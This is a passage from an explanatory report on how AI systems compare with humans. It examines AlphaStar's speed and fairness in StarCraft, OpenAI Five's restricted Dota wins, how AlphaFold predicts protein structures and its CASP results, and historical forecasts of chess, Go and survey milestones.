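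Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. Their five-second peaks in combat were usually between 200 and 350 APM, and he could not confidently say that any had exceeded 450 with useful combat commands. AlphaStar exceeded 400 APM in combat 14 times in its five games against MaNa, without wasted clicks. These figures are approximate because Korzekwa had to judge by eye when a player was mainly fighting. They still support his conclusion that AlphaStar's speed substantially affected the match and undermine DeepMind's use of average APM to dismiss that possibility.

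Speed alone can't explain AlphaStar's ten wins. Earlier StarCraft programs gave tens of thousands of commands a minute, and some could see the whole map, yet Vinyals and colleagues report that none had beaten even strong amateurs. AlphaStar must also have made much better decisions than those programs. We can't tell from the wins how much each advantage contributed.

### AlphaStar on the public ladder

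DeepMind changed the conditions before testing AlphaStar on StarCraft's public ranking, or ladder, later in 2019.

| | Matches announced in January 2019 | Ladder results published in October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | Whole map | Camera |
| Speed | Bursts above 500 APM in combat | At most 22 actions in five seconds |
| Races and maps | Protoss only, one map | All three races, four maps |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Ranked players who had agreed to take part |
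| Result | 10 wins, 0 losses | 61 wins, 29 losses for the final version |

According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement, the game's own counter could record one AlphaStar action as up to three. The new limit of 22 actions in five seconds therefore allowed up to 792 actions per minute (APM) on that counter. In practice, AlphaStar playing Protoss averaged 187 effective APM and never exceeded 587, while human Protoss players averaged 165 and reached 1,814. The highest human figures probably include commands that players repeated by holding down a key.

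AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map, and it could aim outside the camera view more accurately than a person. TLO, who had advised DeepMind and co-wrote the paper, thought its control was excellent but within what a human could theoretically achieve. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports, however, that players watching replays noticed actions that would be extremely difficult or impossible for a human.

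DeepMind tried to keep the test blind by using anonymous accounts. It stopped testing a partly trained version after 50 games because some players noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. It used more accounts for the final version, which played 30 games with each race. AlphaStar was rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These ratings placed it above 99.8 percent of about 90,000 ranked European players and in Grandmaster, the top league.

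That still left more than 100 people above it. TLO's rating was 6,336. Under the rating system's model, the higher-rated player's chance of winning is about Φ(D/568), where D is the difference in rating and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. TLO would therefore have a 54 percent chance against AlphaStar's Protoss and 81 percent against its Zerg. These estimates are rough because each AlphaStar rating is based on 30 games and some players do better against particular races.

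The ladder test also gave opponents little chance to study AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit the program over repeated games. MaNa could still spot weaknesses. Korzekwa describes replays, apparently of AlphaStar, in which the program trapped its own units behind its buildings or kept using a failing tactic. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher quoted by Scientific American, thought AlphaStar was not close to world-champion level.

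To find out how much speed mattered, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under different action limits and rated them against a fixed set of other agents.

| Action limit, compared with the normal one | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,145 |
| 25 percent | 1,419 |
| 50 percent | 1,536 |
| 100 percent | 1,540 |
| 200 percent | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit made almost no difference, and removing it made the agents worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest the faster agents may have spent their training perfecting fights instead of learning a variety of strategies. The experiment is good evidence that AlphaStar did not need its full allowance in October. It is weaker evidence about January, because these agents trained for a shorter time and played other programs. Faster clicking could still be a large advantage against a human who can't match it.

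### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two five-player teams each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, with its own abilities. OpenAI Five used a copy of the same network for each of its five heroes and learned by self-play over ten months. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives its reaction time as 167 to 267 milliseconds, averaging 217. In laboratory tests, people take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, and they probably take longer in a game.

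The bigger difference was what the program could see. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at every step, including the position and health of every visible unit. A human has to find the important units on the screen and click on them for details. All five copies also received nearly the same information, so they had less need to communicate. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites the AI researcher Mike Cook, who noticed that the program interrupted spells and combined attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people. Berner and colleagues did not believe that the interface significantly biased the comparison, but they did not measure its effect.

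OpenAI also restricted the game, allowing only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes and removing items that let one player temporarily control several units. Handwritten scripts controlled which items OpenAI Five bought and which abilities it upgraded.

The smaller set of heroes may have helped OpenAI Five before play began. Teams take turns choosing heroes, and 17 heroes allow 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams. OpenAI calculated the program's estimated chance of winning with every pair, then used minimax to choose its heroes. All 117 heroes would allow about 2 × 10^16 pairs, far too many for this method. In the first game against OG, the reigning world champions, the program's estimate of its chances rose from 52.8 to 65.1 percent after OG's first choice. The estimate could be wrong, but it suggests that OG's experience of choosing from the full set was of limited use.

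OpenAI Five's results improved considerably between 2018 and 2019.

| Date | Opponent | Wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Team of Dota commentators | 2–1 |
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| August 2018 | Pain Gaming and a Chinese team | 0–2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

OpenAI Five lost two of its three games against Team Secret even with restricted rules, which still gave each team several couriers to carry items to the heroes instead of the usual one.

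OG's defeat is weak evidence on its own, since a series between two equal teams would start 2–0 half the time. The 12 consecutive wins from October onwards are better evidence, because equally strong opponents would lose all 12 only about once in 4,096 tries. However, most of these games were private and some used prearranged heroes.

OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days in April 2019, partly to find out whether anyone could exploit it consistently. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 percent. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost, sometimes right after the heroes were chosen. Excluding those games, the program still won 99 percent.

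OpenAI Five was better than nearly every team that played it, but 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. One team won ten in a row, according to Canaan and colleagues. If every team had the same small chance of winning each game, a streak that long would almost never happen, so that team could beat the program reliably for a while, either because it was exceptionally strong or because it had found a weakness it could use repeatedly. Cook had warned in 2018 that the program might play badly in situations that had never come up in self-play.

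### What counts as a fair match

People disagree about what makes a real-time match between a human and a computer fair. Canaan and colleagues list other differences besides speed and view. A program may have far more experience (some AlphaStar agents had played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft), and it doesn't get tired or nervous. A human brings common sense to a new game, such as expecting coins to be worth collecting and fire to be worth avoiding. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need a machine that was essentially a human being. Organisers therefore have to choose which differences to remove.

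The argument for giving a program the same physical limits as a person is that designers balanced these games for people. A unit that is ordinary when a person controls it may be unstoppable when a program controls it perfectly, so a program without limits is in effect playing a different game. DeepMind moved towards human limits in October. It's hard to know how far to take them, though. A program could be required to watch a screen through a video camera and move a mouse with a robotic arm, but solving those problems wouldn't make it a better strategist.

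Korzekwa is more interested in whether machines make better decisions. Everyone already knows that computers are fast and can keep track of many things, so we learn little from a win that depends on those abilities. This is an argument for limits strict enough to rule out speed as an explanation, even if they make the program slower than its opponent. The lowest combat peak Korzekwa found for a winning professional was 215 actions per minute (APM). If a program won with a lower peak, speed would be an unlikely explanation, although its clicks might still be more exact. But strategy also depends on what a player can carry out. For example, splitting an army is a good plan only if the player can control both halves.

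The best argument against limits is that speed is useful. A company choosing between a person and a machine for a job wouldn't slow the machine down to make the comparison fair. Canaan and colleagues accept that fast actions and access to huge amounts of information may be extremely desirable outside games. Calculators surpassed human computers through speed, and nobody considers that result invalid. But a win that depends on speed is poor evidence that a machine would also win at tasks where people have plenty of time to think.

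All three standards are reasonable for different purposes. A match without limits is the best test of whether a machine can do a job, while strict limits are better for judging its strategy.

### Which claims held

With no limits on speed or view, AlphaStar beat strong professionals in December 2018. Korzekwa (2020) dates superhuman StarCraft to that year, but acknowledges that the win over MaNa doesn't prove AlphaStar was the stronger player in general. That date is too early, because ten games on one map against two players can't establish superiority over every human. With limits closer to a person's, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster but was still weaker than the best professionals, and neither version demonstrated superhuman strategy.

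OpenAI Five has a better claim to be superhuman, but only at Dota limited to 17 heroes, and with direct access to game data. Its record doesn't show how it would have done in the full game or against professionals who had time to look for weaknesses.

In May and June 2019 OpenAI trained a new network from scratch with about a fifth of the original computing power, and it beat the final version of OpenAI Five in more than 98 percent of games. Berner and colleagues expected the new network to keep improving, but stopped training because they only wanted to confirm that they could reproduce the original result. The new network played the same restricted version of Dota, so its wins don't show whether a program could beat the world champions with all 117 heroes.

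## How AlphaFold predicts protein structures and how that was tested

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its chemical building blocks. DeepMind entered its second version, AlphaFold 2, in a blind contest in 2020. Independent assessors compared the predictions with structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than any other method, though there was no human champion to compare it with.

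A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and a typical protein has a few hundred. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines the protein's function, such as carrying oxygen or breaking down food. Folding may bring together two amino acids that are far apart in the string.

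Biologists can read protein sequences cheaply, mostly from DNA. To find a structure by experiment, they scatter X-rays off a crystal of the protein or photograph frozen copies of it with an electron microscope. This takes months to years for a single protein, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). By 2021, laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments had covered only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins.

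Researchers had been trying to predict structures from sequences for more than 50 years. Some simulated the forces between atoms, but this took too much computation even for proteins of moderate size. Others looked for clues in how proteins had evolved, and AlphaFold builds mainly on their work.

### Two positions that mutate together

Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. Suppose that in one version, position 12 has lysine, which is positively charged, and position 47 has glutamate, which is negatively charged. If the two positions touch in the folded protein, their attraction helps hold it together. A mutation that puts glutamate at position 12 would make them repel each other, but a second mutation that puts lysine at position 47 would restore the attraction. Over millions of years, positions that touch therefore tend to change together.

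Now suppose a biologist lines up eight versions of the protein. Four have lysine at position 12 and glutamate at position 47, and the other four have the reverse. If the amino acids at position 47 were shuffled at random, the chance that all eight versions would pair a lysine with a glutamate would be 1 in 70.

That still doesn't prove that positions 12 and 47 touch. The four reversed versions may all descend from one ancestor, in which case the double change happened only once. The two positions might also vary together because both touch position 30. Earlier programs used fixed statistical formulas to find these correlations. AlphaFold 2 instead learned during training how to interpret the patterns.

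### From sequences to coordinates

AlphaFold 2 begins by searching databases for sequences related to the protein's own. It arranges them in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. One of the databases, which the AlphaFold team helped to build, contains 2.2 billion sequences sorted into 66 million families. AlphaFold can also use known structures of similar proteins as templates, but it can work without them.

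The main part of the network, the Evoformer, refines this alignment together with a second table that describes how each pair of positions relates in space. For a protein with 300 amino acids, this table has 90,000 entries. Each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks passes information in both directions between the alignment and the pair table. If positions 12 and 47 change together in the alignment, their entry in the pair table changes. The pair table in turn affects which columns of the alignment the network compares next.

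The pair table also has to describe a shape that can exist. If position 12 is 6 angstroms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from position 47, and position 47 is 5 Å from position 80, then positions 12 and 80 can't be more than 11 Å apart. The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for each pair using the entries for the other two sides of every triangle that includes that pair.

A structure module then turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid triangle. All the triangles start in the same place, facing the same way, and the module moves and rotates each one independently over several rounds. It mostly ignores the bonds between neighbours, so it can adjust one part of the protein without moving the rest. Small networks work out the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another. Finally, a conventional physics program repairs any impossible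 bonds, which makes the structure more chemically plausible but no more accurate.

AlphaFold sends its result back through the whole network several times. To see how the prediction develops, Jumper and colleagues trained extra modules that produce a structure after each block of the network. For one protein in the contest, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the predicted shape changed several times and settled only near the end of the last pass.

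AlphaFold also gives every position a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. It is a prediction of how well the distances between nearby atoms will agree with an experiment. Jumper and colleagues checked it on 10,795 recent protein chains and found that the real agreement was, on average, about

0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17.

A score of 90 therefore corresponds to a real value of 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, so the score is right on average but can be wrong for a particular protein.

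### CASP and its scores

The contest is called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, and has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and research groups submit predictions without being able to tune their programs to the answers. The assessors don't know who made which prediction, as *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* explains, so they can't favour a well-known group.

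CASP's best-known score is the global distance test, GDT_TS. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their proper places. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4.

A prediction scores 82 if it places 60 percent of the protein within 1 Å of the correct position, 80 percent within 2 Å, 90 percent within 4 Å and 98 percent within 8 Å. A loose end in completely the wrong place lowers the score by no more than its share of the protein. The other common measure, root-mean-square deviation, squares the distances before averaging them, so one badly placed stretch can make the result much worse. Jumper and colleagues therefore leave out the worst-fitting 5 percent of the protein when they use it.

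AlphaFold 2 competed in the fourteenth contest, CASP14, which had 146 entries. The errors below are medians over 87 domains, sections of protein that fold more or less independently.

| Measure at CASP14 | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the main chain | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Error of all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Summed ranking score | 244.0 | 92.1 |

AlphaFold 2 typically placed the main chain with an error smaller than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 Å. The ranking scores, from *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, add up how far each group was above the average on every target. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that the first AlphaFold won the hardest category in 2018 by a much smaller margin, 52.8 to 36.6.

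Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close match in its training data. The median error was 1.46 Å. This test is harder than the one on domains because it also counts mistakes in how a protein's domains fit together.

### How close to the experiments

The best predictions for each target at CASP14 had a median GDT_TS above 90. Even a perfect prediction would not score 100, because laboratory structures contain errors too. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the best predictions improved slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. They think most predictions for single proteins now agree with experiment about as well as the experimental uncertainty allows.

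Poor predictions kept getting rarer while the best stayed about as accurate as before, as one would expect if the plateau reflected a ceiling on accuracy rather than methods that had stopped improving. For three targets in 2024, an assessor compared the predicted and published structures with the original microscope data and suggested corrections to the published ones.

### What "superhuman" means without a champion

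No unaided person can read a sequence of 300 amino acids and write down the coordinates of the protein's several thousand atoms. The programs that AlphaFold 2 outperformed were already much better at this than unaided people, so by that standard structure prediction was superhuman long before 2020.

A more useful comparison is with experts who have their own software. For much of CASP's history, groups whose members adjusted predictions did better than fully automatic servers. In 2024, a server scored highest on single proteins, so automatic prediction has overtaken software-assisted human judgement, at least for this kind of target.

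AlphaFold 2 is much faster than laboratory experiments. It needs about a minute on a graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids, plus time to search the databases. It can't be shown to be more accurate in the same way, because assessors score its predictions against the laboratory's results. Showing that a prediction is more accurate than a particular experiment requires further evidence, such as the microscope data in those three cases.

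AlphaFold's superiority is therefore more like a calculator's than a chess program's. It gives roughly the answer that a slow and expensive procedure would have given, but in minutes. Unlike KataGo, it has no opponent looking for its weaknesses, so its average results should be a good guide to everyday use, but only for proteins like those in the contest. Laboratories tend to solve the structures of proteins that don't move much. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem, but told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that a string of related problems remains.

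### Where the predictions fail

AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences. Adding sequences beyond about 100 helps very little. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large sequence databases and repeated the CASP14 predictions, the mean score fell by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. AlphaFold 2 is also weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

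Many proteins work by changing shape, but AlphaFold normally predicts only one shape. Cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction, is open on its own and closes when certain drugs bind to it. AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, predicts the closed shape with or without the drug. In 2024, CASP included ten targets with several distinct shapes, and the assessors counted five as partial successes. Participants produced an accurate structure for a shape not already known in only one of those five.

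Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually draws them as long, loose ribbons with low confidence scores, so a biologist can tell that the drawing doesn't represent a real structure.

Mutations are difficult for a different reason. A single mutation changes one letter in one row of an alignment that may have thousands of rows, so AlphaFold often returns almost the same structure even if the real protein would no longer fold properly. In 2022, however, several CASP groups correctly predicted that one mutation would make two copies of a protein swap parts, which nobody had seen that protein do before. One success is too little to rely on, and doctors usually want to know whether a mutation causes disease, which a structure alone doesn't show.

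### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes two main changes from AlphaFold 2. The network processes the alignment much less, with four blocks instead of 48. It also replaces the structure module with diffusion, a method better known from image generators. During training, the developers add random noise to the atom positions in known structures, and the network learns to remove it. To make a prediction, the network starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step.

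Diffusion can handle almost any molecule without special rules for its chemistry, but it introduced new mistakes. The network sometimes predicts an orderly structure for a stretch of protein that has none. Abramson and colleagues made this less common by adding predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold to the training data. Another mistake was showing part of a molecule in mirror image, which happened in 4.4 percent of predictions in a test on small molecules bound to proteins.

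AlphaFold 3 was only slightly more accurate than AlphaFold 2 on single proteins. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* reports that on 12 targets from the 2024 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a mean GDT_TS of 82.5 and AlphaFold 3 had 83.0 or 83.8, depending on who ran it. AlphaFold 3 was also slightly better for groups of proteins, but Elofsson (2025) found in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that this difference disappears if AlphaFold 2 generates a very large number of candidates.

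The improvement was clearer for drug-like molecules, where AlphaFold 3 beat every group that took part. Its median error was just over 1 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist choosing the next compound to make would need an error below 1 Å, so about half of the predictions were good enough. Many of the test molecules resembled ones with known structures, and other research has found that accuracy drops sharply for molecules that don't.

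Predicting how tightly a molecule binds was much harder. The best ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.42 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), which means that, if there were no ties, it put about 71 percent of pairs of molecules in the right order. The groups did no better after the organisers gave them the real structures, so inaccurate structures were not the main obstacle.

### Systems of 2026

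In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, reported that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult set of proteins with bound molecules. In May the research institute Biohub released ESMFold2, which builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that Biohub used it to predict 1.1 billion structures, compared with more than 260 million in Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. Biohub found ESMFold2 better than AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins bind to each other. Martin Steinegger, a biologist who worked on AlphaFold 2, wondered how well ESMFold2 would do on proteins unlike any already known, which had been a weakness of the first ESMFold.

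The seventeenth CASP ended in Rome in November. Xinhua reporters 毛 and 杨 (2026) write in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a Chinese team came first in predicting the structures of single proteins, using a system that runs several prediction programs and picks the best result. DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team by then.

General-purpose models can now predict structures too, though less well. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested coding agents on the targets from the 2024 contest without letting them use specialised networks. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures and 24.1 without. The agents came close to AlphaFold 3 when they could copy from a similar structure, but scored less than half as much when there was none.

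Some of this ability may come from memorization. Tu (2026) presents evidence in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* that the latest Claude models learned from large collections of sequences. But the models could also predict amino acids in 56 proteins that became public only after the models were trained and had no close relatives among proteins published earlier, so they must have learned some general patterns as well as particular proteins.

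### Laboratory data instead of self-play

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which generated its own training data within days, AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures determined by laboratories. Even at three months each, 100,000 structures represent 25,000 years of laboratory work. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) therefore credits AlphaFold's success partly to decades of experiments.

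AlphaFold 2 produced some of its own training data. Jumper and colleagues had an early version predict structures for about 350,000 sequences and kept the ones with high confidence scores. They trained a new network from scratch, taking three quarters of its examples from these predictions and the rest from the archive. To keep the new network from copying the old one, they made the examples harder, for instance by removing some of the related sequences. The final network was considerably more accurate.

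Training AlphaFold on its own predictions is less powerful than self-play because nothing checks the predictions. The rules of Go determine who won each training game, but AlphaFold has no comparable rule for judging a structure. A confident mistake can therefore enter the next round of training, and only another experiment would reveal it.

Neural networks have been less successful with RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into complex shapes but has few experimentally measured structures. The archive released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. In that year's CASP, neural networks were no better at predicting RNA than traditional methods, and nearly all predictions were poor unless a similar structure was already known. RNA may also be harder to predict for chemical reasons, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the shortage of data is the more likely explanation. Data are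 also short for drug-like molecules, and a British project called OpenBind plans to fill that gap by measuring 500,000 new structures in five years.

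## Forecasts of chess, Go and other milestones against the actual dates

Two of the founders of AI research expected a computer to become world chess champion 30 years earlier than it did. Several well-known forecasts for Go were between 9 and more than 80 years too late, although one that extended the existing trend was off by only a year. Since 2016, AI researchers have also forecast dozens of narrower milestones in surveys. As of December 2026, their largest known errors were in mathematics, where AI was decades ahead of the typical forecast.

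### Chess

In a 1957 talk, printed the following year, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing. They gave the same ten years for a computer to prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics would value, according to Conversable Economist, a blog that reprints much of the talk. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources, suggests that one reason for such optimism was that some researchers believed the principles behind great chess were behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they would soon find them.

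The field as a whole was more cautious than its most quoted members. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, but 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate some of the early claims when they repeat them. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, but he predicted in the same passage that people would keep an economic advantage in many jobs.

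In 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, bet £500, more than half a year's salary, that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program CHESS 4.7 (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*). By his own account, Levy later published an article that named 1997 as the first year in which a program would beat a reigning world champion (HuffPost UK, *The Games Computers Play*). Experts on a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player (Computer History Museum, *Endgame*).

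Chess programs had been improving steadily all this time. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimates that they gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with roughly half of the gain coming from faster hardware. Each doubling of a program's speed adds a similar number of points, so regular doublings raise its rating in a nearly straight line. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to Carlsen's record of 2882 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). At 50 points a year, a program would cross that range in about 42 years. Simon mentioned in 1957 that several computers knew the rudiments of chess, so a line starting at 800 that year would reach 2882 in 1999, two years after Deep Blue's victory.

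This calculation uses a slope that Grace measured after the event. Nobody could have known it in 1957, but by 1984 the panel had about two decades of fairly smooth progress to look at.

### Go

In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat the best Go players. Levy expected this to happen in about 2035. He reasoned that strong Go players can't explain why one position is better than another, so programmers would have no knowledge to put into a program. AlphaGo avoided this problem by learning from games.

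Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, said in 2014 that a machine would need "maybe ten years" to beat a professional without a handicap, though he added that he didn't like making predictions. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that quotes his interview with Wired, also reports that Feng-hsiung Hsu gave a similar estimate in 2007. Hsu was nearly right about the date, but he wrongly expected alpha-beta search to succeed and doubted that Monte Carlo search would matter much.

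| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer chess champion by 1967 | Judgement | 30 years late (1997) |
| Levy, 1968 | No computer beats him at chess by 1978 | Judgement | Correct |
| Levy, mid-1980s | Program beats the chess champion in 1997 | Probably the trend in computing speed | Correct |
| Hut, 1997 | Go: a century or more | Judgement | At least 81 years early (2016) |
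| Levy, until 2015 | Go: about 2035 | Judgement | 19 years early (2016) |
| Hsu, 2007 | Go: about 2017 | Judgement | 1 year early (2016) |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, 2011 | Go: 2015 | Extrapolation of program ratings | 1 year late (2016) |
| Coulom, 2014 | Go professional beaten without handicap in about 2024 | Judgement | 9 years early (2015) |
| Michael Bowling, early 2015 | Go: within five years at most | Judgement | Correct (2016) |

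The common claim that AlphaGo arrived a decade before experts expected it fits Coulom's forecast but not Bowling's. Coulom knew the subject as well as anyone, but Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved limit poker, was equally well qualified and predicted that Go would take five years at most. Nobody had systematically surveyed experts about Go, and quoting only the forecasters who were surprised makes the surprise look universal.

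The trend in Go programs' strength gives a better estimate of how early AlphaGo was. Go players measure differences in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start for an even game. According to Grace, programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. In 2014 they needed four stones against a professional, so at that rate they would have needed none in 2018. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, two to three years earlier. Yamashita's extrapolation was closer to the actual date, though he might have given a later one if he had repeated it in 2014, because progress had slowed by then.

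### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

Katja Grace of AI Impacts led a series of surveys that are a fairer test of forecasting than famous quotations, because researchers answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes. In 2016 her team contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017)). The respondents estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay. On average they expected 20 of the 32 within ten years.

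Respondents had to say when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A milestone can therefore be scored as feasible even if nobody has attempted it.

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median forecasts from 2016 with events up to 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than expected, and six had come later or were still overdue. Only one outcome, the failure to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range the researchers had considered 90 percent likely.

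A stricter test is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. By February 2023 the 2016 median forecasts scored 0.21, and randomly swapping the forecasts among the milestones raised this to 0.31. The researchers therefore had some idea of which tasks would come first, but they did only slightly better than someone who always answered 50 percent.

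Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and about 740 respondents, and the forecasts were badly wrong. By the time Alexander checked, nine milestones had happened, all earlier than the new median forecasts. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10 percent chance of happening so early.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
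| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
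| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |

Some of these events had already happened when the researchers were asked to predict them. Pluribus had beaten poker professionals three years earlier, but the median respondent expected that milestone in 2027. Pluribus never played a tournament, where chip stacks change, so a careful reader could have considered the milestone still open. Respondents may also have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about the past. Neither point explains the median forecasts of four to ten years for the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey.

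Researchers also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. In 2022, researchers expected Angry Birds to come first.

### The 2023 survey and the mathematics milestones

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a larger survey from October 2023. The 2,778 respondents, 15 percent of those contacted, came from six publication venues, and about 250 of them estimated a date for each of 39 tasks. Compared with 2022, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11. The average shift was only one year, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two surveys.

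Respondents put publishable theorems 22 years away, in 2045, and a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem 27 years away, in 2050. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics questions, each with a million-dollar prize. The 2045 date for theorems is later than the 2037 in the table, but this doesn't prove that researchers became more pessimistic, because the methods differ. Alexander's figures are medians of individual answers, whereas Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

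A December 2024 survey gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 28 years earlier, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Such systems can presumably also match the best undergraduates in the Putnam mathematics competition, a milestone the 2016 respondents had expected in 2051. The 2016 survey had looked unbiased in 2023, but its two longest forecasts were both about mathematics, and both now seem decades too long.

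A different question produced a much earlier date. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The median answer was 60 percent (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), but a quarter of the experts gave 81 percent or more and another quarter gave 30 percent or less (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). Part of the difference from the 2024 survey must come from the wording, since helping with a proof is easier than finding one alone.

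Angry Birds is the opposite case. The task is to play new levels better than the best humans, and researchers hold a regular competition for it, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The long delay is most likely because no leading laboratory put serious effort into a game with little scientific or commercial value. In 2026 such a laboratory could probably build a winning program within a year, and the survey's definition of "feasible" requires only that. By that definition, the milestone may have been feasible for years before anyone could prove it.

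### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

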